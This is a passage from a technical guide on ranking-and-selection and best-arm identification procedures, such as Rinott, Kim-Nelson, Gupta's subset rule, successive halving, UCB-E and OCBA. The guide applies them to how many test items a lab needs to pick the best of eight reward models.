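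With eight candidates, α = 5% and a first batch of 200 items, h_R is about 3.5. For δ = 2 points, Rinott's procedure would then need about 5,500 items for A, 7,300 for H and 50,000 across all eight candidates. H, the weakest candidate, gets the most items because pass-or-fail results vary most when accuracy is near 50%. The procedure uses only the variances from the first batch, so testing of H continues even if H is already too far behind to win.

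A small first batch can also make the procedure underestimate a candidate's variance. A candidate that is 95% accurate on safety items has a 36% chance of passing all of the first 20. Its sample variance would then be zero, and the procedure would not test it again. For pass-or-fail items, Bechhofer's formula with σ² = 0.25 is simpler and avoids this problem.

### Kim and Nelson's early elimination

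In 2001, Seong-Hee Kim and Barry Nelson published a procedure that drops candidates as soon as they are clearly behind. It extends an earlier procedure by Edward Paulson, which required known variances.

1. Run n₀ items on each candidate. For each pair of candidates, calculate S², the sample variance of the item-by-item difference between their results.
2. Calculate N = c²S²/δ² for each pair, where c² = (n₀ − 1) × [(2α/(k − 1))^(−2/(n₀ − 1)) − 1] and k is the number of candidates.
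3. After r items, drop any candidate that trails another survivor by more than (δ/2) × (N/r − 1).
4. Run one more item on each survivor and repeat step 3. Stop when one candidate is left. If several remain after r has passed the largest N, pick the one with the highest measured score.

In the example, with n₀ = 200 and δ = 2 points, c² is about 8.7 and N is about 8,000 for A and B. The procedure would eliminate B if A led by 39 points after 200 items, 7 points after 1,000, or 1 point after 4,000. The required lead is large at first because early scores are noisy and the procedure checks them so often. The table shows roughly when, on average, the procedure would eliminate each of A's rivals.

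| Candidate | Gap (points) | Items before elimination |
|---|---|---|
| H | 16 | 540 |
| G | 11 | 740 |
| F | 8 | 960 |
| E | 6 | 1,220 |
| D | 4 | 1,670 |
| C | 2 | 2,710 |
| B | 1 | 4,010 |

Including A's 4,010 items, the total is about 16,000, compared with 41,000 for Bechhofer's procedure. Hong and Nelson (2005) likewise describe elimination as reducing the expected number of samples compared with Rinott's procedure. If the lab could use 8,000 items on average, it could set δ at about 3.3 points instead of 4.5. But the total varies from run to run, and two nearly equal candidates can take up to about 8,000 items each, more than Bechhofer's 5,100. A lab with a hard limit would need a plan for what to do if it ran out of items.

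Kim and Nelson's procedure still takes more samples than necessary, because it divides α equally among the rivals and adds up their chances of beating the best candidate. Several rivals can beat the best candidate in the same unlucky run, so the sum overstates the risk of a wrong selection. The excess sampling grows with the number of candidates. *A Fully Sequential Elimination Procedure for Indifference-Zone Ranking and Selection* (Frazier, 2014) gives a procedure that avoids dividing α. Its bound on the probability of correct selection is almost exact in the worst case, and it takes significantly fewer samples in numerical experiments.

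### When several candidates are within δ of the best

All these guarantees of correct selection apply only if the best candidate leads by at least δ. Eckman and Henderson (2018), in *Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures*, regard this as a serious flaw. A lab does not know the true gaps, and if it has many good candidates, some are likely to be close together. In the example, B is one point behind A, so with δ = 2 the guarantee does not apply. Even with 5,100 items per candidate, Bechhofer's procedure would pick A only about seven times in eight.

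Picking B would be fine, since the lab has said it does not mind a one-point loss. But a guarantee of correct selection does not ensure that the procedure picks B, or any other good candidate, when it misses A. Eckman and Henderson prove this with a contrived procedure. It runs more items than Bechhofer's and picks the leader if its lead over the runner-up exceeds r standard errors, with r fixed in advance. If the lead is smaller, it discards both and picks one of the others at random.

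When the best candidate is at least δ ahead, the extra items make a clear lead likely enough to meet the guarantee. But if two candidates are tied at 76% and the other six are at 70%, the procedure can fail badly. With r = 3 and δ = 2 points, it runs about 27,000 items on each candidate. The two leaders finish within three standard errors of each other 99.7% of the time, and when they do, the procedure discards both and picks a candidate six points worse.

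Eckman and Henderson therefore prefer a guarantee of good selection, which means that the procedure has probability at least 1 − α of picking a candidate less than δ behind the best, whatever the true scores are. Bandit researchers call this a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. It implies the guarantee of correct selection, because when the best candidate leads by δ or more, no other candidate is less than δ behind.

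Bechhofer's procedure passes this test. With probability 1 − α, every Z is below h, so each rival's measured score minus the best candidate's is less than δ minus the rival's gap. A rival can finish first only if that difference in measured scores is at least zero, so its gap must be less than δ.

The same argument gives a slightly stronger result. *On Multiple Decision Methods for Ranking Population Means* (Fabian, 1962) shows that the winner's measured lead over the runner-up can be subtracted from δ without raising the error probability. If the winner, B, measures 76.8% and the runner-up, A, measures 75.9%, with 1,000 items each and δ = 4.5, the lab can state with 95% confidence that B is at most 3.6 points worse than the best candidate.

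For other procedures, Eckman and Henderson give two main conditions under which correct selection implies good selection. One is that a candidate's chance of having the highest measured score within any group depends only on the true scores in that group. If we lowered the true score of every good candidate except the best until it was exactly δ behind the best, the guarantee of correct selection would apply. The best candidate would then outscore all the others, including the bad ones, with probability at least 1 − α. Under the condition, its chance of outscoring all the bad candidates doesn't depend on the other good candidates' true scores, so that chance is at least 1 − α without the change too, and whenever the best candidate outscores all the bad ones, the candidate selected is good.

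Rinott's procedure meets this condition, as do others that give each candidate its own items and set the number of items without looking at the average scores. Procedures that test every candidate on the same items can also meet it. Eckman and Henderson also prove good selection for a 1957 procedure designed for pass-or-fail results, where candidates' measured scores can tie.

The other condition is that raising one candidate's true score never makes the lab more likely to pick a different candidate. Elimination can violate this. Suppose a lab tests three candidates briefly, keeps the top two and then tests those thoroughly. If the weakest candidate improves, it will sometimes push the best one out in the first round and then lose to the middle one, so the lab becomes more likely to pick the middle one. A weaker condition also suffices, namely that raising a candidate's true score never makes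 the lab more likely to pick something worse than that candidate.

Neither condition is easy to check for procedures that eliminate candidates one by one. Eckman and Henderson report that the published proof of good selection for Kim and Nelson's procedure is incorrect, and that Frazier's procedure has no such proof. Nobody has shown that either procedure picks bad candidates too often. A lab that wants a proven guarantee can use the modified version of Paulson's procedure from *Fully Sequential Ranking and Selection Procedures with PAC Guarantee* (Zhong and Hong, 2018), though it is somewhat less efficient. A guarantee of good selection still doesn't limit how bad the pick can be in the remaining 5% of cases.

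### Testing all candidates on the same items

So far each candidate has had its own items. If all of them answer the same items, much of the effect of hard items cancels out when the lab compares them. Simulation researchers call the equivalent technique common random numbers. If two candidates' results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

2σ²(1 − ρ) / n.

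At ρ = 0.5, this variance is half what it would be with separate items, so the lab needs half as many items. For δ = 2 points, n falls from 5,100 to about 2,600. The constant h stays at 2.34 as long as every pair of candidates has the same correlation.

The saving is much larger when one label serves all eight candidates, as with ready-made preference pairs. The lab then needs about 2,600 labels, costing about $3,300, instead of 41,000 judgments. With 8,000 labels, it could set δ at 1.1 points. If a judge must assess each candidate's own pick, the lab needs up to 20,500 judgments, although candidates that pick the same response can share a judgment.

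A lab can estimate the benefit from a pilot by counting disagreements. Let d be the share of items that one candidate passes and the other fails. The variance of their difference on a single item is at most d, so

n = h²d / δ².

Two candidates with 75% accuracy disagree in this way on 37.5% of items if they are independent, and on about 19% if their correlation is 0.5. If d differs from pair to pair, the lab can use the largest value and replace h with 2.45, which gives each of the seven rivals an equal share of α. This adds about 10% to the number of items and works whatever the correlations are.

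Kim and Nelson's procedure benefits from shared items because it calculates S² from the differences between candidates' scores. Rinott's does not, because it assumes separate items for each candidate. For shared items, Goldsman and colleagues describe a two-stage procedure by Nelson and Frank Matejcik that estimates a single variance for the differences. When all candidates share each label, dropping weak ones saves only a little computing, but the lab can still stop buying labels once one candidate is left.

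### Choosing δ

A lab should work out δ from what it wants the reward model to achieve. Suppose it would not change its plans for less than half a point of policy quality, and each point of reward-model accuracy adds a quarter of a point of policy quality. Then δ, the smallest difference in accuracy that matters, is 0.5 / 0.25, or 2 points.

The second figure is hard to know and may be very small. Even if accuracy had caused all the differences in policy quality among Malik and colleagues' nine ordinary Tulu-based reward models, one point of accuracy would add only about 0.06 points of quality (1.2 / 19). Half a point of quality would then correspond to a δ of about 8 points, which requires only about 320 separate items per candidate. A lab in that position should use the rest of its budget for short training runs.

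The lab can also compare the cost of a smaller δ with its value. Reducing δ from 4.5 points to 2 with separate items costs about $43,000 more and lowers the largest acceptable loss by 2.5 points. That is worthwhile only if a point of accuracy is worth more than about $17,000 to the lab. The threshold is probably higher, since most selections lose less than δ.

Eckman and Henderson argue that δ should express how large a difference the lab can tolerate. They warn against choosing a very small δ just so that the best candidate's lead is likely to exceed it, because a smaller value only increases the number of samples the procedure needs. Fan and Hong (2014) also raise the concern about wasted samples and point out that users often find δ hard to specify.

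Fan, Hong and Nelson (2016) offer a procedure that needs no δ and continues until it separates the candidates. In the example, it would run roughly 77,000 separate items on A and as many on B to detect a one-point difference, and it might never stop if the two were exactly equal. The paper also gives a version that uses δ as a stopping rule.

Sometimes the lab has another reason to prefer a candidate, such as speed or a better licence. Goldsman and colleagues show that Bechhofer's procedure also gives, without further testing, a confidence interval for the difference between each candidate and the best of the others. With B at 76.8%, A at 75.9% and δ = 4.5, the interval for A runs from 5.4 points behind to 3.6 points ahead. If A is half the size of B, the lab can decide whether the saving justifies the risk that A is as much as 5.4 points worse. Nelson's *Let's Do Ranking & Selection* is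 a practical tutorial on such procedures, with R code.

### Mistakes that invalidate the sample size

Some labs may choose δ after seeing the results, which is a mistake. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 separate items on each candidate, sees B lead by 0.9 points and then sets δ to 0.9. For that δ, 1,000 items per candidate guarantee only about a 28% probability of correct selection, not 95%. With Bechhofer's procedure, it is also a mistake to stop as soon as the leader looks far enough ahead, because the procedure assumes that n was fixed in advance. Kim and Nelson's elimination rule allows for repeated checks.

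Another mistake is to use the formula for pooled accuracy when the score is a weighted average of several domains. If domain i has weight w_i and n_i items whose scores have standard deviation σ_i, the variance of the weighted score is the sum of w_i²σ_i²/n_i. RewardBench 2's domains differ in size. If σ² were 0.1875 in each, the standard error of the overall average would be 1.2 points, compared with 1.0 for pooled accuracy. The 1,865 prompts would give only as much precision as about 1,300 spread evenly across the domains. A lab that makes its own items can avoid most of this loss of precision by dividing them among the domains in proportion to w_i × σ_i.

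Goldsman and colleagues note that moderate departures from normality do little harm, but that performance gets much worse when a candidate's results depend on one another. Suppose a lab draws five response pairs from each prompt, and results from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so δ = 2 points requires about 11,300 pairs per candidate instead of 5,100. The lab should average the results for each prompt and treat that average as a single observation when it estimates σ. It should use any additional labels on new prompts before adding pairs to the old ones.

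## Screening the candidates: subset selection

Bechhofer's procedure always picks one candidate, even when the test results barely separate them. With 8,000 separate items, the lab in the example can only be confident that its pick is within about 4.5 points of the best. In papers published in 1956 and 1965, the statistician Shanti Gupta let the number of selected candidates vary instead. The lab runs as many items as it can afford and keeps a set of candidates that contains the best one with a stated probability. If the results barely separate the candidates, the set is large. Statisticians call this subset selection, and a lab can use it to discard weak candidates before paying for more demanding tests.

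### Gupta's rule and its proof

Suppose each candidate answers its own n items, and a single item has standard deviation σ. Gupta's rule keeps every candidate whose measured score is at least

(highest measured score) − h·σ·√(2/n),

where h is the constant from Bechhofer's formula, 2.34 for eight candidates and α = 5%. With 1,000 items each, the margin is 2.34 × 0.433 × √0.002, or about 4.5 points.

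Kim and Nelson (2003), in *Selecting the Best System*, give a short proof that the set contains the best candidate with probability at least 1 − α. The rule drops the best candidate only if some rival outscores it by more than the margin. As before, let Z be the amount by which chance favours a rival, measured in standard errors of σ√(2/n). The rival's lead is then Z standard errors minus its gap, so the best candidate stays in the set if, for every rival,

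Z ≤ h + gap / (σ√(2/n)).

No gap is negative, so it is enough that every Z is at most h. By the definition of h, this happens with probability 1 − α.

Bechhofer's procedure has no such margin, so its guarantee of correct selection requires a gap of at least δ. Gupta's guarantee holds for any true scores and any n, but the lab cannot control the size of the set. In the worst case, when all eight candidates are equally good, each stays with probability 95%, so the set has 7.6 members on average.

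### Who stays in the example

Suppose the lab runs 1,000 items on each candidate and gets the scores below. B leads with 76.8%, so the cutoff is 72.3%. The last column gives the simultaneous 95% confidence intervals that come with Bechhofer's procedure.

| Candidate | Measured accuracy (%) | Points behind B | In the set? | True score compared with the best of the others (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
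| B | 76.8 | 0 | Yes | −3.6 to +5.4 |
| A | 75.9 | 0.9 | Yes | −5.4 to +3.6 |
| C | 74.6 | 2.2 | Yes | −6.7 to +2.3 |
| D | 72.9 | 3.9 | Yes | −8.4 to +0.6 |
| E | 69.3 | 7.5 | No | −12.0 to 0 |
| F | 68.8 | 8.0 | No | −12.5 to 0 |
| G | 64.1 | 12.7 | No | −17.2 to 0 |
| H | 60.7 | 16.1 | No | −20.6 to 0 |

As Kim and Nelson point out, the set contains exactly those candidates whose intervals extend above zero. The intervals also show that a candidate can be in the set without being good. D stays because it might be slightly better than all the others, but it might also be 8.4 points worse than the best.

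The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n. If the same scores came from 250 items each, the margin would be 9.1 points and the set would also include E and F. With 4,000 items each, it would be 2.3 points and the set would exclude D. With 16,000, it would be 1.1 points and only B and A would remain. A candidate has roughly an even chance of remaining in the set when the margin equals its gap. The margin reaches 8 points at about 320 items per candidate and 1 point at about 20,500. Screening is therefore useful for removing weak candidates with few items, but not for separating the strongest ones. With the example's true accuracies and 1,000 items each, the set would contain A more than 99% of the time and D about half the time, and it would have about 3.5 members on average.

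Testing every candidate on the same items makes the set smaller. Nelson shows an equivalent effect by simulating 100 designs for a queue. Ten runs of each design left 16 in the set, and 100 runs of each left seven. When all the designs used the same random inputs, ten runs of each left only three.

Nelson also warns against adding tests and reapplying the rule until one candidate is left. Each look at the results gives the best candidate another chance to fall outside the margin, and h allows for only one look.

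### Unequal numbers of items

Existing results often cover different numbers of items for different candidates. Eckman, Plumlee and Nelson (2020), in *Revisiting Subset Selection*, describe a version of the rule for this case. It keeps a candidate i if no other candidate j leads it by more than

z·√(σ_i²/n_i + σ_j²/n_j),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability (1 − α)^(1/(k − 1)). For eight candidates and α = 5%, z is 2.44, slightly more than h.

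If E's 69.3% had come from only 200 items, the margin between B and E would be 8.6 points instead of 4.8, and E would stay in the subset. The lab has to compare every pair, because the leader may have been scored on too few items to eliminate any other candidate. For example, a candidate that scored 78% on 50 items would lead the table, but most eliminations would come from comparisons with B, which was scored on 1,000 items.

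### Limiting the size of the set

A lab may have the budget for follow-up tests on only three candidates. *Indifference-Zone Subset Selection Procedures* (Chen, 2007) describes a procedure that Koenig and Law published in 1985 for choosing a set of fixed size m that contains the v best candidates. It again requires an indifference zone, because no procedure can guarantee that a fixed-size set contains the best candidate when many are nearly tied.

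With v = 1, the best candidate only has to outscore the m-th highest of its rivals. If seven rivals are tied, the highest of their measured scores is on average 1.35 standard errors above their true score, but the third highest is only 0.35 standard errors above it. For δ = 2 points and α = 5%, the lab would therefore need about 2,200 items per candidate if it kept three candidates, instead of 5,100 if it kept one. With 1,000 items per candidate, keeping three would let it set δ at 3 points instead of 4.5.

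Sullivan and Wilson (1989), in *Restricted Subset Selection Procedures for Simulation*, treat m as the maximum subset size, so the subset can have fewer than m members if the results are clear. With a stated probability, it contains at least one candidate within δ of the best. They suggest making m small enough to leave resources for a more intensive study.

A lab that would accept any good candidate can also shrink Gupta's set by subtracting δ from the margin. With δ = 2, the margin in the example falls from 4.5 points to 2.5, which removes D from the set. Eckman and Henderson prove that such a set contains a candidate less than δ behind the best with probability at least 1 − α, provided that each candidate has its own items and one margin applies to all of them. If the lab ran 5,100 items per candidate, the original margin would equal δ, so only the leader would stay and the rule would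 be the same as Bechhofer's procedure.

### Screening first and selecting afterwards

*Simple Procedures for Selecting the Best Simulated System* (Nelson, Swann and colleagues, 2001) combines subset selection with Rinott's two-stage procedure. The lab uses the first batch of tests to estimate variances, as in Rinott's procedure, but also to drop every candidate that trails another by more than the margin for that pair minus δ. If several remain, the lab applies Rinott's second stage only to them.

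The procedure fails if the screen drops the best candidate or the final selection passes it over. Allowing each error a probability of α/2 keeps the total at or below α. Boesel (2000), in *Adaptively Choosing the Best Procedure for Selecting the Best System*, instead gives each stage a success probability of √(1 − α), which is almost the same as an even split when α = 5% (about 97.5% per stage). The split can be uneven, but the lab must fix it before looking at the results. In the example, allowing the screen an error probability of 1% would leave 4% for the selection. The screen would then have a margin of 5.7 points and keep the same four candidates.

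Screening helps most when many candidates are weak. In Boesel's simulations with evenly spaced true scores, 96% of the candidates survived when there were five, but only 3% when there were 500. When all the other candidates were tied at δ below the best, the screen eliminated very few.

Screening once requires more sampling than eliminating candidates continuously. In Kim and Nelson's illustration with five inventory policies, the screen removed three after ten runs of each policy, but the full screening procedure still took 588 runs, compared with 232 for their elimination procedure. Elimination requires a decision after every run, however, so a lab that books annotators weeks ahead may find it easier to screen once and order labels in two batches.

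### Screening with results the lab already has

Boesel, Nelson and Kim adapted this approach to cases where test results already exist. Their procedures, in *Using Ranking and Selection to "Clean Up" after Simulation Optimization* (2003), use those results to screen out the obviously inferior candidates and run new tests only to choose among the rest. This suits a lab that has old leaderboard scores for all its candidates. Gupta's rule does not require a particular n, so the lab can screen without running new tests. Benchmark accuracy is also most useful for ruling out poor reward models.

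The lab must then decide whether to include the old results in the final averages. Boesel explains that if the lab includes them, the selection stage must still use the constant for all k candidates, even if only a few survive. The old scores helped determine which candidates survived, so the lab cannot treat those scores as a new sample. If the lab discards the old results and runs fresh items, it can use the smaller constant for the number of survivors.

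Suppose the eight scores in the table are old results from 1,000 items each, and the lab has money for 8,000 new items. With α = 2.5% for the screen, the margin is 5.1 points, and B, A, C and D pass. The table compares four ways of using the new items, with Bechhofer's constants and a total α of 5%.

| Plan | Items counted per finalist | δ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the old results and test all eight | 1,000 | 4.5 |
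| Combine old and new results for all eight | 2,000 | 3.2 |
| Screen, then use only new results for four | 2,000 | 3.2 |
| Screen, then combine old and new results for four | 3,000 | 2.9 |

The last plan gives the smallest δ, but it is valid only if the lab decides on 3,000 items per survivor before it sees the old scores. Otherwise those scores would influence the sample size as well as the averages. The plan that uses only new results doesn't have this restriction, and it also guarantees good selection. Eckman and Henderson leave open whether procedures that reuse the screening data guarantee it too.

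Starting afresh compares better with reusing old results as the number of candidates grows. With ten old results per candidate, Boesel found that starting afresh took an average of 94 tests per candidate when there were five candidates, compared with 88 for reusing the old results. With 25 candidates, starting afresh took an average of 53 tests and reusing the old results took 73. A lab may also wait for the screen's outcome before choosing the option that needs fewer tests, but the proven limit on the error probability then rises from α to 1.5α.

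### When old results have shaped the list

If a lab took its eight candidates from the top of a 160-model leaderboard and wants the best model on it, the screen has to cover all 160. Going from eight models to 160 raises the constant h from 2.34 to about 3.15 and the margin, with 1,000 items per model, from 4.5 to 6.1 points. The larger screen is valid because the list of 160 existed before the lab looked at the scores.

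The problem is worse when earlier scores influence which candidates exist, as when a lab repeatedly modifies whichever reward model scores best and tests the new versions on the same kind of items. Eckman and Henderson (2016), in *Challenges in Applying Ranking and Selection after Search*, show how this can invalidate the guarantees. They constructed a search that adds a candidate δ better than the truly best one so far whenever that one also has the highest measured score, and a candidate δ worse whenever it does not. The search keeps replacing the best candidate until one gets an unlucky score, and that candidate then stays the best with that score. The final list therefore tends to contain a best candidate that looks worse than it is.

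Eckman and Henderson set each procedure's guarantee at 95% and ran 10,000 trials for each list length, from 10 to 1,000 candidates. The probability of correct selection fell as low as 75% for Bechhofer's procedure, and the probability of keeping the best candidate fell to 50% for a modified version of Gupta's rule. Rinott's procedure never fell below 97%, because it normally runs more tests than it needs. The search is designed to make the procedures fail and relies on knowing the true scores, so the drops would probably be smaller in a real lab. But the later paper *Reusing Search Data in Ranking and Selection* (2018) calls into question the guarantees of established procedures that reuse such data, and a poster by Eckman and Henderson (2020) includes the 2003 clean-up procedure among them.

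The remedy is to use the old scores only to draw up the list, then screen and select with fresh items. The same applies to a public reward model if its developers used the benchmark to choose which version to release.

### Choosing among the survivors

When several candidates survive screening, Eckman, Plumlee and Nelson see a chance to choose among them using criteria the test did not measure. For a reward model, these might be running cost, licence, safety or robustness to a change of policy.

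The lab should apply strict requirements before the screen. Gupta's rule guarantees only that the set contains the candidate with the highest true score. If that candidate then fails a safety minimum, the screen may already have removed the best of the safe candidates.

The lab can apply preferences such as low cost after the screen, but the screen may drop a cheap candidate that is slightly behind the best. If the lab adds δ to the margin, each candidate within δ of the best stays with probability at least 1 − α. With δ = 2, the margin becomes 6.5 points, and the same four candidates survive in the example.

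Knowing how likely each survivor is to be the best helps the lab weigh cost against quality. Eckman, Plumlee and Nelson describe a Bayesian method that calculates these probabilities and adds candidates to the set, most likely first, until the total exceeds 1 − α. If the lab assumes no prior knowledge of the true scores, the probabilities in the example are about 63% for B, 29% for A, 7% for C and less than 1% for D, so the Bayesian set is B, A and C. Unlike Gupta's guarantee, these probabilities depend on the prior, but they give the lab a good reason not to pick D just because it is cheaper.

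If no other consideration settles the choice, the lab can pick the leader or run a test closer to actual use. Malik and colleagues needed 768 GPU-hours for each reinforcement-learning run. At that rate, training one policy with each of four surviving candidates would take 3,072 GPU-hours, half as much as for all eight.

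## Spending tests adaptively: best-arm identification

Screening lets a lab revise its plan once, after the first batch of results. A lab can also revise it after every batch or every item, giving the next test to the candidate it most needs to know about. Machine-learning researchers call this best-arm identification. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine whose arms pay out at different, unknown rates. Each arm stands for a candidate and each pull for one test. In most bandit research, the goal is to win as much as possible while playing, but in best-arm identification only the final choice counts.

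### Fixed confidence and fixed budget

*Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) describes two versions of the problem. In the fixed-confidence version, the lab chooses an error probability α, and the procedure keeps testing until it can identify the best candidate with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds whatever the candidates' true scores are, as long as there is no tie for first place, but the lab does not know in advance how many tests it will need.

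In the fixed-budget version, the lab can afford T tests, and the procedure is designed to minimize the chance of a wrong pick. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the procedure does not have to certify its answer. A lab with money for 8,000 items gets a pick, but no statement of how likely the pick is to be right.

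The symbol δ can confuse readers who move between fields. Bandit researchers use it for the error probability, which statisticians call α. Statisticians use it for the indifference zone, which corresponds to the tolerance ε in bandit papers.

### How many tests certainty takes

The number of tests needed to tell a rival from the best candidate grows in proportion to 1/gap². The usual measure of a problem's hardness adds this up over all the rivals:

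H = Σ 1/gap².

In the example, with gaps written as fractions, B contributes 1/0.01² = 10,000 to H, C contributes 2,500, and the other five together contribute about 1,200. H is therefore about 13,700, and B accounts for nearly three-quarters of it.

Garivier and Kaufmann proved that the average number of tests in any fixed-confidence procedure is at least

T* × (1 − 2α) × ln((1 − α)/α).

The part that depends on α is 2.65 for α = 5% and 4.5 for α = 1%. T* depends only on the true scores. An alternative is any set of scores under which a different candidate would be best, and T* comes from dividing the tests so that the hardest alternative to rule out becomes as easy as possible to rule out.

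T* has no simple formula, but for normally distributed results with standard deviation σ, it lies between 2σ²S and 4σ²S. S is H plus a term for the best candidate, calculated from the runner-up's gap. In the example, S is about 23,680, so 2σ²S is 2 × 0.1875 × 23,680, or about 8,880. Finding the best candidate with 95% certainty therefore takes at least 8,880 × 2.65, or about 23,500, tests on independent items. The exact T* for these eight scores raises the minimum to about 44,000 tests, with A and B each receiving about 45% of them.

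A budget of 8,000 items cannot provide that certainty, however the lab allocates them. Even if the lab knew that only A and B mattered and tested each on 4,000 items, it would pick A only about 85% of the time. Kim and Nelson's elimination procedure needed just 16,000 items in the same example, but its guarantee with δ = 2 points does not cover a one-point lead.

The lab might still have enough tests to guarantee good selection, meaning a pick within δ of the best. Replacing every gap smaller than δ with δ in the sum gives a rough estimate of the number needed, which is between 4,500 and 9,000 tests for δ = 3 points. Adaptive testing might therefore reduce the guaranteed tolerance from 4.5 points under equal allocation to about 3.

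### Successive elimination

Successive elimination, also called racing, is the simplest fixed-confidence procedure. It works like Kim and Nelson's procedure but needs no δ. Each round, it runs one item on every remaining candidate and drops any that trails the leader by more than the current margin. It stops when one candidate is left.

The margin has to allow for the lab checking the results after every round. Garivier and Kaufmann prove that a suitable threshold for pass-or-fail results is L = ln(2t(k − 1)/α), where t is the total number of tests so far and k is the number of candidates. If each survivor has had r items, the corresponding margin is roughly

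2σ√(L/r).

With this threshold, the procedure drops the best candidate with probability at most α, whatever the true scores are. The number of items needed to drop a weaker candidate is roughly proportional to L/gap².

After 1,000 items on each of the eight candidates, L is 14.6 and the margin is 10.5 points. Gupta's rule, which accounts for only one look at the results, has a margin of 4.5 points. With a total budget of 8,000 items, successive elimination would typically drop H after about 400 items and G after about 890, then use up the budget with six candidates left. Garivier and Kaufmann found that a much lower threshold, ln((ln t + 1)/α), was still too cautious in their simulations. That threshold would cut the margin to 6.3 points, but it had not been proved valid.

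Some labs have neither a set budget nor a required confidence level. For them, *Balancing Performance and Costs in Best Arm Identification* (Harding and Kandasamy, 2025) proposes minimising the expected loss from a wrong pick plus the cost of the tests. Its procedure eliminates candidates in the same way, but also caps the number of items each remaining candidate is tested on. If several candidates reach the cap, it picks the one with the highest score.

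The cap matters because small gaps are expensive to resolve. Let c be the cost of one test divided by the cost of a wrong pick. Harding and Kandasamy show that when the gap between two candidates is below about σ√c, no testing plan does much better than a guess once the lab counts the cost of the tests. If a test costs $1.30 and a wrong pick costs $2,000, this threshold is about 1.1 points, so the lab should not pay much to separate A from B.

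### Successive halving

Successive halving divides a fixed budget equally among rounds. In each round, it tests all remaining candidates equally, then drops the lower-scoring half. Eight candidates need three rounds, so each round gets about 2,670 of the 8,000 items.

| Round | Candidates | New items each | Total items each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 333 | 333 |
| 2 | 4 | 667 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 1,333 | 2,333 |

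Each finalist ends up with about 2,330 items, compared with 1,000 under equal allocation. If A and B both reach the final, the standard error of the difference between them falls from 1.9 points to about 1.3. The chance of ordering them correctly rises from about 0.70 to 0.79.

They reach the final together only about 60% of the time, because C often takes one of the places. A drops out before the final in about one run in nine. Over the whole procedure, the lab would pick A about 73% of the time, compared with 64% under equal allocation. Equal allocation would need about 15,000 items to do as well.

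Guarantees for such procedures use a slightly different measure of hardness. If the candidates are numbered from best to worst, H₂ is the largest value of j/gap_j² among the rivals. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, gives the form of the bound for Successive Rejects, a relative of successive halving that drops one candidate at a time. Its error probability falls at least as fast as

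exp(−c·T / (H₂ ln k)),

where c is a constant. Once the budget is large, doubling it roughly squares the error probability, so a chance of 1 in 10 becomes about 1 in 100. In the example, though, H₂ is 20,000 and T/(H₂ ln k) is only 0.19. The bound promises nothing useful until that ratio is well above 1.

### UCB-E

UCB-E, which Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck published in 2010, never formally eliminates anyone. After each result, it calculates an optimistic score for every candidate,

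measured score + √(a/n),

where n is the number of items the candidate has had and a is a number the lab chooses. It then tests the candidate with the highest optimistic score. A candidate can earn another test by doing well or by having had few tests. When the budget runs out, the lab picks the highest measured score.

Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, restate the guarantee. If a = (25/36)(T − k)/H, the error probability is at most

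2Tk × exp(−(T − k)/(18H)).

A lab cannot set a this way, because H depends on the unknown gaps. Zhou and colleagues used a = 1, which worked best in their experiments. The bound is also very loose. For 8,000 tests in the example it exceeds 100,000, which is uninformative because a probability is never more than 1, and it falls to 5% only at about 5 million tests. It shows that the probability of error eventually shrinks exponentially, but a lab should plan its budget by simulating the procedure on plausible true scores.

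### Optimal computing budget allocation

Researchers in computer simulation developed their own answer to the fixed-budget problem. Optimal computing budget allocation, which Chun-Hung Chen and colleagues described in 2000, starts from the division of tests that would be nearly ideal if the lab knew the true scores. Each rival i gets a number of items proportional to (σ_i/gap_i)². The best candidate, b, gets

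n_b = σ_b × √(Σ n_i²/σ_i²),

where the sum runs over the rivals. In practice, the lab puts its current estimates into the formula, runs a batch, and recalculates.

The table compares how four methods would allocate 8,000 items if every measured score matched the true one. The last row shows how often A would outscore B if the lab fixed these allocations in advance.

| Candidate | Equal allocation | Successive halving | UCB-E (a = 1) | Computing budget allocation |
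|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 2,330 | 4,750 | 3,440 |
| B | 1,000 | 2,330 | 1,670 | 3,330 |
| C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 840 | 830 |
| D | 1,000 | 1,000 | 340 | 210 |
| E | 1,000 | 330 | 180 | 90 |
| F | 1,000 | 330 | 110 | 50 |
| G | 1,000 | 330 | 60 | 30 |
| H | 1,000 | 330 | 30 | 10 |
| A outscores B | 70% | 79% | 79% | 83% |

The ideal division assigns nearly 85% of the items to A and B. UCB-E assigns the leader far more items than necessary, so B's score remains the main source of error. Successive halving uses more items on weak candidates, but it requires only two intermediate decisions.

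### Whether a fixed budget is harder than fixed confidence

For fixed confidence, Garivier and Kaufmann proved a lower bound on the average number of tests each problem requires. Their Track-and-Stop procedure estimates the ideal division of tests as it goes, and its average number of tests approaches that bound as α approaches zero. Qin asked in *Open Problem* (2023) whether a similar result holds for a fixed budget. Two papers from 2026 address different parts of that question.

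Balagopalan and colleagues show that identifying the best arm with a fixed budget is no harder than with fixed confidence, apart from logarithmic factors. They convert any suitable fixed-confidence procedure into a fixed-budget one. The conversion splits the budget into equal stages and runs the procedure in each, starting with a very low allowed error probability and raising it at each stage. It cuts off any run that has not finished by the end of its stage and returns the answer from the first run that finishes.

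With 8,000 tests and eight candidates, the recommended settings would give nine stages of 888 tests each. Even the last stage, with an error probability of 37%, would need more than 2,000 tests on average in the example, so probably no stage would finish and the lab would get an arbitrary candidate. The result matters more for theory and for problems with extra structure than for a lab in this position.

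Goldberger compares adaptive procedures with a "static oracle", an imaginary lab that knows the true scores and divides its tests in the best fixed proportions. Many simulation procedures are designed to approach these proportions, and researchers had hoped that one of them might also match the oracle's error rate. Goldberger proves that with three or more candidates, every procedure has some set of true scores for which its error probability falls more slowly than the oracle's as the number of tests grows.

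With eight candidates and normally distributed results, the rates differ by a factor of at least

1 + Σ 1/(1 + √(j − 1))², for j from 3 to 8,

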